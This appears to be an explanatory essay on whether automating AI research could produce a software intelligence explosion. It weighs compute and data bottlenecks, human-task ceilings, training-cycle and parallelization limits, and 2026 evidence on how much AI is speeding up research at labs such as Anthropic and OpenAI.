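They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. Accounting for training compute also completely changes the basic version's estimate, which should not happen if raw compute is the right measure.

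The near-frontier version relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, a ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the estimate of σ depends only on whether companies with a given amount of training compute employed fewer people when wages rose relative to compute prices. They did not employ fewer people, but fast-growing companies have other reasons to hire, and the headcounts include operations and product staff.

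Even the one-third ratio is doubtful. In Epoch AI's breakdown for the same year, nine times as much compute was used outside the final training runs as in them. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* says that the projections behind such figures list $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research compute, but that it is unclear what this split means. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over the years would. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

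### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

The two estimates correspond to different views of how large experiments need to be. If tests on small models show what will work on large ones, researchers need only a modest number of chips, and more labour can make better use of them. If useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

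History offers some evidence against a very low σ. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argued that the ratio of labour to compute has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this persuasive and moved towards a σ above 0.83. But he thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less than the amount of raw compute.

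Chan and colleagues suggest several ways around the bottleneck, including better extrapolation from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full scale were reliable, a company could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind does not remove the bottleneck. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as the research workforce grew.

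Researchers already use scaling laws, formulas that predict the performance of large models from small ones, but these predictions can be wrong. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how developers should divide extra compute between a larger model and more training data. Their formula, one of the best-known scaling laws, recommended too little data, and later research traced the error partly to the small size of the models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the balance with the "Chinchilla" scaling law, named after one of their models.

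Better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. AI labour and experiments would then double together, which doubles research effort in the production function whatever the value of σ. The outcome would depend on r again, as it does without a compute bottleneck. But Chan and colleagues note that the same improvement also goes into the leading models. If each experiment has to match those models, it will take up as large a share of the chips as before.

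Some research needs few large experiments. For example, Flash Attention speeds up a central step in language models without changing the number of calculations, and engineers can check such a program without training a leading model. But these gains can run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already using a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

They also describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars, including the cost of experiments. Human work kept producing improvements at higher spending. The agents' results come from a single run, but they suggest that cheap experiments are not enough if the AI runs out of good ideas.

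### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide strong evidence that experiments must be large in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of model that came before the transformer. The total was still below 100 times after they added published estimates for improvements they could not test.

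Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers improved efficiency 352-fold and that correcting the balance between model size and data improved it another 3.7-fold. Both gains depend on scale. Together they make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold improvement that the researchers could account for.

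The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the extrapolation is long. It is also sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with scale, and there is little published evidence on that. But the direction of the result is plausible, and it affects forecasts in two ways.

First, some apparent progress in algorithms may come from growth in compute. Suppose a company keeps using the same modern design and trains it with more compute each year. Its algorithms seem to become 63% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, but don't improve at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. If compute stopped growing, this part of the trend would stop too, even with unlimited researchers.

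Second, small experiments may not identify the best ideas. A new design could look unimpressive in a small test, or even do worse than the existing one, and still be far better at full scale. A company with many AI researchers and few chips might therefore discard a design as important as the transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales, but say this may be because researchers expected compute to keep growing and so looked for algorithms that work at large scale. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithm, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do. A software intelligence explosion would also begin with the largest stock of chips yet built, so existing large-scale algorithms would keep their advantage. Companies would lose the extra gains from further growth in compute,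 and nobody knows how much of that loss a change of research direction could make up.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Statistics on past spending cannot easily separate these possibilities, because compute, staff and algorithms all improved together. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose three kinds of test:

- **Data against algorithms:** train old and new models on old and new data to find out how much of software progress comes from each.
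- **Randomised compute budgets:** give researchers different amounts of compute at random and compare how much they discover.
- **Scaling tests:** check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

Patel and Han (2026) ran a test of the first kind. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they compared advances in model design, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, with advances in training data. The old data was about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The new data included much larger collections, which developers filter by predicting which text will improve a model. Better data accounted for most of the gain, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that model design mattered much less. Their experiment was small, so it could have missed gains that appear only at scale. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the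 main design changes since 2017 helped about equally at every size they tested.

Gundlach and colleagues partly carried out the scaling test. They compared designs across a range of sizes, but all were far smaller than leading models. Ho and Whitfill expected this difficulty, since testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, and few organisations have that much.

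The randomised test of compute budgets would measure the bottleneck most directly, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed it among the evidence they would like to have. They warn that it would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of human teams. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from more researchers alone but a great deal from doubling both, that would suggest a low σ, though their answers would only be informed guesses.

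### Will AI research run out of data?

If better data drives much of software progress, a shortage of data could slow the feedback loop even when compute is plentiful. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that data has driven much of the progress in recent years, although he sees signs that algorithms are starting to contribute more. He counts the success of reinforcement learning partly as progress in data, because models had to become good enough to earn some rewards before they could learn from them.

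The clearest shortage is of internet text. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 its supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for AI systems that are more capable than they are. Filtering the existing text helps, but Cunningham and colleagues think it probably gives only a one-time boost.

Ho and Whitfill are more hopeful about the data used after initial training, because AI can help produce it. Models for mathematics and coding already learn from their own attempts, which a program checks. Ho and Whitfill add that AI could filter data, invent more varied problems and build new training environments. A software intelligence explosion could therefore happen even if most progress came from data.

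AI research suits this approach because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the model learns faster. AI companies also have detailed records of their own research to learn from. In biology, an agent may have to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond to treatment, and the results are often noisy and expensive. An AI could therefore improve faster at designing AI models than at designing medicines.

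But producing much of this new data takes compute. Testing a training method uses chips whether the goal is to make a discovery or to train an AI to do research. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would ease the data shortage partly by worsening the compute shortage. Short experiments are also the easiest way to get checkable results, but they may not show what works at full scale.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating. The objection is weaker for AI research than for the idea that AI would then quickly automate the rest of the economy, because a company needs to automate only its own research to start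 the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues allow for such a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms while a data shortage holds back its other abilities.

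## Could tasks AI cannot do, or steps that take time, set the pace?

At an AI company, AI might write and test code almost instantly while people still choose the research directions. Or AI might do all the research but still have to wait for each new model to finish training. Either the human work or the waiting could limit the pace of research, even if chips and data were plentiful.

### How much the remaining human tasks hold back

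In 2019, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Charles Jones returned to the subject with Christopher Tonetti in a 2026 working paper subtitled "How weak links tame the growth explosion". The tasks in such models are complements, which means doing more of one only partly makes up for doing too little of another. Output therefore depends heavily on the task that people or machines do least well.

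Tadepalli applies this kind of model to AI research. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks, people have to do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. Then even unlimited AI labour can multiply the output of the human researchers by at most

ceiling = (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, so automating 90% of the tasks can raise research output at most tenfold. When σ is 0.5, the limit is 100-fold, because the company can reorganise its research to substitute work that AI can do for some of the work that only people can do.

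Progress would speed up by less than research output would grow. In Jones's model, the exponent λ determines how much a larger research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, then 100 times the output makes progress ten times as fast. If λ is 0.39, the value for chess, it makes progress six times as fast.

The ceiling is very sensitive to the last few tasks. With a σ of 0.5, raising automation from 90% to 99% of tasks raises the ceiling from 100-fold to 10,000-fold. How fast the human share is shrinking therefore matters more to a forecast than its size on any one day. Aghion and his co-authors treated full automation as the condition for explosive growth, since any fixed set of human tasks eventually holds back everything else. But if the set keeps shrinking fast enough, the ceiling keeps rising, and research can accelerate indefinitely even though people always do some of it.

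### More tasks or more AI researchers?

Unlike Jones's model, Tadepalli's does not assume that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. It separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Within a single task, the model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so an AI that writes better code for the same money counts as more efficient.

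The table applies Tadepalli's formula for research output with a σ of 0.5. The human researchers' output without AI is 1.

| AI labour compared with human labour | Output with 90% of tasks automated | Output with 99% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10,000 |

With 90% of tasks automated, expanding AI labour beyond 1,000 times human labour adds almost nothing. Economists call this the Baumol effect. As some tasks become very cheap, the rest make up a growing share of the total cost. With only ten times as much AI labour as human labour, automating more tasks also adds almost nothing, because the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

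Efficiency gains work like population growth among AI researchers. Without them, a fixed number of AI researchers would face harder and harder problems, and progress would fade even if AI could do nearly every task. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires two ratios to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

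The first is the same r as before, applied to the cost of running AI instead of training it. The second compares growth in the ceiling with growth in research effort. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates, so if either is below 1, a very high value of the other can't compensate.

### From time horizons to a share of tasks

Efficiency is fairly easy to define in terms of existing data, but nobody has a complete public list of AI research tasks and how many of them AI can do. Anthropic has rated 378 categories of its own research work but published only totals. Tadepalli instead estimates how fast the human share is shrinking from METR's time horizons, using four assumptions:

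- The difficulty of a task is the time a human expert needs for it.
- An AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no task longer than that.
- Tasks count in proportion to their length, so one ten-hour task counts as much as ten one-hour tasks.
- Above a few hours, task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work in tasks longer than T hours falls in proportion to T^(−k).

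A larger k means that long tasks make up less of the work. Tadepalli estimates that k is 1.31, using the 96 tasks in METR's collection that have suitable human timings. With that value, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the share of work left to people by 2^(−1.31), or about 0.4. If people still had to do 10% of the work, one doubling would leave them with 4% and the next with 1.6%.

The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Part of that growth came from larger training runs, which would not keep growing if the stock of chips were fixed. Tadepalli therefore counts only the 46% that an earlier study attributed to better algorithms. The human share then shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93, or about 1.16 a year, which would leave less than a third of it after a year.

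Research effort, measured by the number of staff at leading AI companies, has grown at a rate of 0.86 a year. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for σ, from an Epoch AI model of automation, because nobody has estimated σ for AI research tasks. The capability returns are then 1.16/(0.39 × 0.86), or 3.45 with unrounded inputs.

Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates of efficiency growth. He gives half the weight to an estimate of how quickly open models have come to need less computing power for a given score on graduate-level science questions. The average is 0.92 a year, and dividing it by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

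Both point estimates are above 1, but a simulation over the uncertain inputs produced an explosion in only about half of its runs. Each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the ceiling about elevenfold but makes AI only 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed. On these figures, AI would take over the remaining tasks quickly enough, and the outcome would depend on whether developers could get enough extra AI labour from the same chips.

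There are reasons to doubt the high capability estimate. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, but those 15 account for about three quarters of the working time in the sample. None took more than 18.5 hours. The fitted distribution therefore implies that a model with a 12-hour horizon, such as Claude Opus 4.6, could already do more than 80% of the work. That may be true of tasks like METR's, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that AI helped much less with other parts of research than with coding. Tadepalli's calculation doesn't depend on the 80% figure, because it uses only the rate at which the human share shrinks. But that rate may also be unreliable if METR's tasks are a poor guide to how much AI can do.

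Some tasks may also be hard for AI for reasons other than length. Choosing between two research directions might take an expert an hour and still be beyond an AI that can write software for a week without help. If AI could never do 5% of research work, however long its time horizon became, the ceiling would be 20-fold for a σ of 0 and about 2,200-fold for a σ of 0.61. A permanent human role would therefore hold research back severely only if the tasks were very poor substitutes for one another.

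Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it overstates the chance of an explosion. It also treats superhuman skill at a task as just another efficiency gain, so it can't represent an explosion driven by AI that chooses research directions far better than any person. That is the main route to very fast progress in the AI Futures Model.

### Progress in chips and the wider economy

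Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can sustain each other. Suppose each doubling of research effort brings 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. Both figures are below 1, but if AI does the research in both fields, the two gains together expand AI labour by 1.2 doublings, more than the one doubling of research effort that produced them.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study such effects in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a model with many research sectors, where advances in one make research in others more productive. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation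 in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough, a condition similar to Tadepalli's on capability.

The simulation assumes that AI has already taken over software research, so to forecast when an explosion will happen, a forecaster would have to add the six years to a date for full automation. The simulation also lets the stock of chips grow, because economic growth can pay for more of them.

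The singularity would also come later than the intelligence explosion. If growth followed a simple curve that reached infinity after six years, it would be three times as fast as at the start after four years, and ten times as fast after about five years and five months. Most of the acceleration would come in the last few months, when physical limits are most likely to make the model wrong.

An earlier piece, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, and higher still for all three combined. These odds are judgements that draw on mathematical work by two of the same researchers, so they add little independent support. They also make dates harder to forecast, because chip production, the loop most likely to keep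 accelerating, depends on building factories, which takes years, while software, which could run fastest, has only about even odds.

### When does growth reach infinity?

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines which feedback loops could produce a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve of AI capability rises to infinity. Suppose capability A improves at a rate f(A) that depends only on its current level. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up the times for all the gains from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

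t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, its value is the time t* at which capability becomes infinite. With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, t* is 1. With f(A) = A, which describes ordinary exponential growth, the integral diverges, so capability never becomes infinite.

Models in the style of Jones make f(A) a power of A. In those models, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a result of the formula they use. If f(A) is A × log(A), growth is faster than any exponential, but the integral is still infinite. The solution is

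A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

A starts at 10 and reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and more than 10²⁰ after three, but it is finite at every date.

Growth could take this form if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from each other's work. Ord thinks this is a narrow possibility, since duplicated effort or a growing shortage of good ideas could easily cancel the logarithmic factor. But the example shows that rising growth rates don't necessarily lead to a singularity. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, the rate could keep rising by ten percentage points a month forever without producing one.

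The integral covers every future level of A, so measurements over a limited range can't determine its value. An r above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion. Ord argues that forecasters should also look at whether r is changing and how much developers can shorten the feedback loop.

The superexponential curves in the AI 2027 model could reach an infinite time horizon without a corresponding leap in general intelligence. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite when the machine stops failing. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses, at any length, but the AI could still lack creativity or be slow to learn from experience.

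### A three-month training cycle

Equations like these assume that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, researchers may have to finish training a new model before it can contribute. Ord calls the time for one round of the loop the "generation time" and argues that it largely determines how explosive growth can be.

Suppose a new model takes three months to train, and its capability equals the previous model's capability plus the square of that capability. If capability starts at 1, it is 2 after three months, 6 after six months, 42 after nine months and 1,806 after a year. In the corresponding continuous equation, with three months as the unit of time, capability reaches infinity after three months.

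If each generation of AI takes a fixed time to develop, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, and each adds a finite improvement. Growth therefore cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvements become. The same is true if developers can shorten the development time, but not below some minimum.

Growth can reach infinity only if the rounds shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If the first round takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's calculation, they all fit into six months. If the rounds take 3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 months and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

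The size of each gain matters little in Ord's analysis. If infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into six months, capability becomes infinite even if the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because those gains have no finite total. If the rounds don't get shorter fast enough, only finitely many can happen by any given date, so capability stays finite however large the gains are.

A training cycle would also delay the more modest acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated, in which software quality doubles nine times in 17 months and the last doubling takes about 15 days. If the AI researchers keep making discoveries but can use them to expand their own workforce only when a new model arrives, once every three months, the nine doublings take about two years with the same exponents.

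An intelligence explosion can still happen if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to train. Suppose training cycles start at three months and each is 10% shorter than the last, until they reach a minimum of one week. They reach it after about 24 cycles, or a little over two years. If each cycle makes AI 20% better, AI improves about twofold a year at first and about 13,000-fold a year once cycles last a week. From then on, growth is exponential, and each calendar year brings 13 years of progress at the original pace.

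Ord expects progress to follow roughly this pattern. It would speed up as AI took over the research and shortened the loop, continue at a fast exponential pace once the loop could get no shorter, and level off as improvements ran out.

### Can developers shorten the loop?

One reply to the argument from generation time is that AI can improve without a new model. Developers can train an existing model further or improve its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper titled "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining". If a company upgraded the AI systems doing its research every week in this way, those systems could help with the next upgrade long before the next full training run finished.

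Ord accepts that some loops are very short. An AI can redesign a scaffold in seconds, while designing a better initial training process could take months and designing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. But he doubts that the shortest loops could sustain an explosion, because each improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold would probably make some gains and then run out of useful changes until someone improved the model itself.

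The importance of this objection depends on how much developers can improve one model before they need to train another. If repeated upgrades could double its usefulness for research several times, a few long training runs might be enough for an intelligence explosion. If upgrades could double it only once, the slower training cycle would soon limit the pace of progress again.

Another reply is that AI could shorten training itself. Ord discusses a proposal by Eth and Davidson in which each generation of AI makes the next one slightly faster to train and run. If developers could repeat this forever, and the speed-ups were large enough, growth would reach infinity. Eth and Davidson don't claim that developers could repeat this forever, and Ord expects training times to hit a minimum.

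Efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make the next model more capable. Suppose better software makes training four times as efficient. A company with a three-month training run could produce an equally good model in about three weeks, or keep training for three months with four times the effective compute and get a better model. The best choice would depend on whether a better model or an earlier one did more for research, and it could change as the explosion went on.

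Companies have often let training runs grow longer instead. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the longest runs will probably stop lengthening by around 2027. That would remove one source of delay but would not by itself shorten the loop. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, so that forecasters could see whether the loop was getting shorter.

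### How many researchers can work at once?

If each generation takes time, a company could try to get more out of each one by running more AI researchers. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so many of them can usefully work together at once, and builds this limit into Jones's model.

Trammell's model adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing research among many workers and combining the results. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to coordinate them. Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project, are one example. A factory simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once would be another.

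In AI research, the limit has two main causes. The first is that some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Faster chips would help, but in a software intelligence explosion developers have only the chips they started with. The second is that researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work, which gets harder as their number grows.

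Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records immediately. Trammell therefore expects automation to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

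After the initial jump, the outcome depends on how quickly the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, Jones's model still gives the right answer. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The effect on timing could be large. In the 17-month calculation, r is about 1.39. If the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once is the limiting factor from the start, and it grows by 0.8 doublings for each doubling of software quality, the effective r falls to 0.8 × 1.39, or about 1.11. Progress still accelerates, but becoming ten times as fast takes about four and a half years. With 0.6 doublings, the effective r is about 0.83, and progress slows over time.

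An r below 1 rules out an explosion on fixed inputs in both Jones's model and Trammell's, but in Trammell's an r above 1 isn't enough to predict one. Trammell thinks research has usually been short of researchers, not of ways to coordinate them, so we can't estimate the other number his model needs from past growth rates. A shortage of ways to coordinate researchers would become important only when the workforce grew far faster than it ever has.

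The limit also does not apply to every way AI could speed up research. Each AI researcher could get better at choosing experiments, which would speed up progress without a larger workforce. The argument is therefore strongest against forecasts that rely on running millions of copies of a roughly human-level AI.

Trammell proposes measuring the limit directly by having larger and larger groups of AI agents work for a fixed period on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how far better coordination tools can raise it.

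## How much does AI speed up AI research now?

In late 2026, people still ran AI research, with a great deal of help from AI. Forecasters want to know how much that help speeds up the research, but AI companies mostly publish how much of the work AI does. That share is large and has risen quickly, while estimates of the speedup are much smaller.

### How much of the work AI does

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its programming tool, Claude Code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, and OpenAI as saying that it uses AI in practically every part of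 the company.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Redwood Research has argued that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers probably become less than twice as productive, since AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort.

Even when the extra work AI does is valuable, it may do little to speed up research. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would have done without AI, so it made the company's software more reliable without adding four years of research.

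The share of code also doesn't show how closely people direct the AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of autonomy based on an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Anthropic describes work at AL4 as work that Claude "leads". Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

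Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude studied how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The ratings of Claude's autonomy therefore come from Claude models. The steps in the scale can also exaggerate a change. If much of the work was already near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of it to AL4.

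The index measures the share of work that Claude leads, not how much AI speeds up the work, though Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. If Claude's lead on 26% of the work saved all the human time that this work used to take, and AI saved no time on the rest, the staff could do about 1.35 times as much. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other three quarters, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

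In May 2026, Clark's *Automating AI Research* noted that OpenAI wanted to have an "automated AI research intern" by that September. In early September, the company published an update on its efforts to automate research. Two months earlier, it had reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds AI labour valuable, since it could have used the same chips for experiments. But the share could have risen from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.5% to 50%, and Cunningham and colleagues had no figure for its level.

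### From faster staff to faster progress

Controlled evidence on productivity is scarce and mostly old. An influential METR trial found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced open-source developers less productive. Those tools did far less on their own than the agents of 2026, so the result is weak evidence of AI's effect today. Anthropic still cites METR's research as evidence that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

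Nearly all the newer figures are such self-assessments. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

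Even if staff produced four times as much, progress would be less than four times as fast, because research also needs compute for experiments. Suppose labour has a weight of a third, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. With the stock of chips fixed, four times the labour then gives 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times the research effort. If λ, the exponent for duplicated effort in Jones's model, is 0.5, progress would be only about 1.26 times as fast, even with eight times as much code.

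Estimates differ on how much staff productivity affects the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity uplift it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if AI made the staff work about five times as fast. If the pace of progress is a power of staff productivity, a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's. Redwood's post would give radically shorter timelines if it accepted the fourfold figure.

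### Has progress itself sped up?

Another test is whether models have improved faster since AI took over much of the coding. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's figures, the company's models improved at a steady rate until Mythos Preview in April 2026. AI wrote a rapidly growing share of Anthropic's code in the year before Mythos Preview, so if this had sped up research a lot, the models should have started improving faster earlier.

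The size of the later jump depends on where the new trend begins. If it begins with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it begins with Claude Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The larger increase depends heavily on a single model, because Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6 and scored roughly eight points higher.

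A faster trend could also have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI scores began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, almost a year before Claude Code. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that the time horizon on the company's own research tasks grew slowly in mid-2026, which also counts against a large acceleration.

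The strongest evidence for a real speed-up comes from METR, which studied Anthropic between August and October 2026 using internal data, benchmark scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, while other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

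On these figures, AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. The 80% is a guess, and AI improves most easily on well-specified tasks. METR also found that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

A doubled pace is not yet self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI contributes enough to research to bring that about. Their condition is that three factors multiply to more than 1:

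return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI gain from better algorithms > 1

The return to research, r, is estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency is assumed to triple each year, based on a 2024 estimate for the initial stage of training. Research effort is an average of its inputs, weighted by spending. It is also assumed to triple each year, because the number of staff at leading companies and the stock of chips have each grown roughly threefold a year. This gives r = ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.

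The last factor is how much a model's score rises when algorithms improve. Across many models, ECI scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, so tripling compute adds about 7 points (6.5 × ln(3) ≈ 7.1). Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds the same 7 points, because it also triples effective compute.

They have almost no direct evidence for the middle factor, x, so they work out how large it would have to be. For 1 × x × 6.5 to exceed 1, x must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by about 15%.

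To see why this is the threshold, suppose algorithms become three times as efficient, which adds about 7 points to the next model's score. At the threshold, those 7 points triple research effort. If the return to research is 1, the extra effort exactly offsets the greater difficulty of finding new ideas, so the next tripling takes as long as the last. If each point increases research effort by more than the threshold amount, the next tripling comes sooner.

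To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. By the end, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, 7 more points multiply research effort by only about 1.9, and the next tripling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

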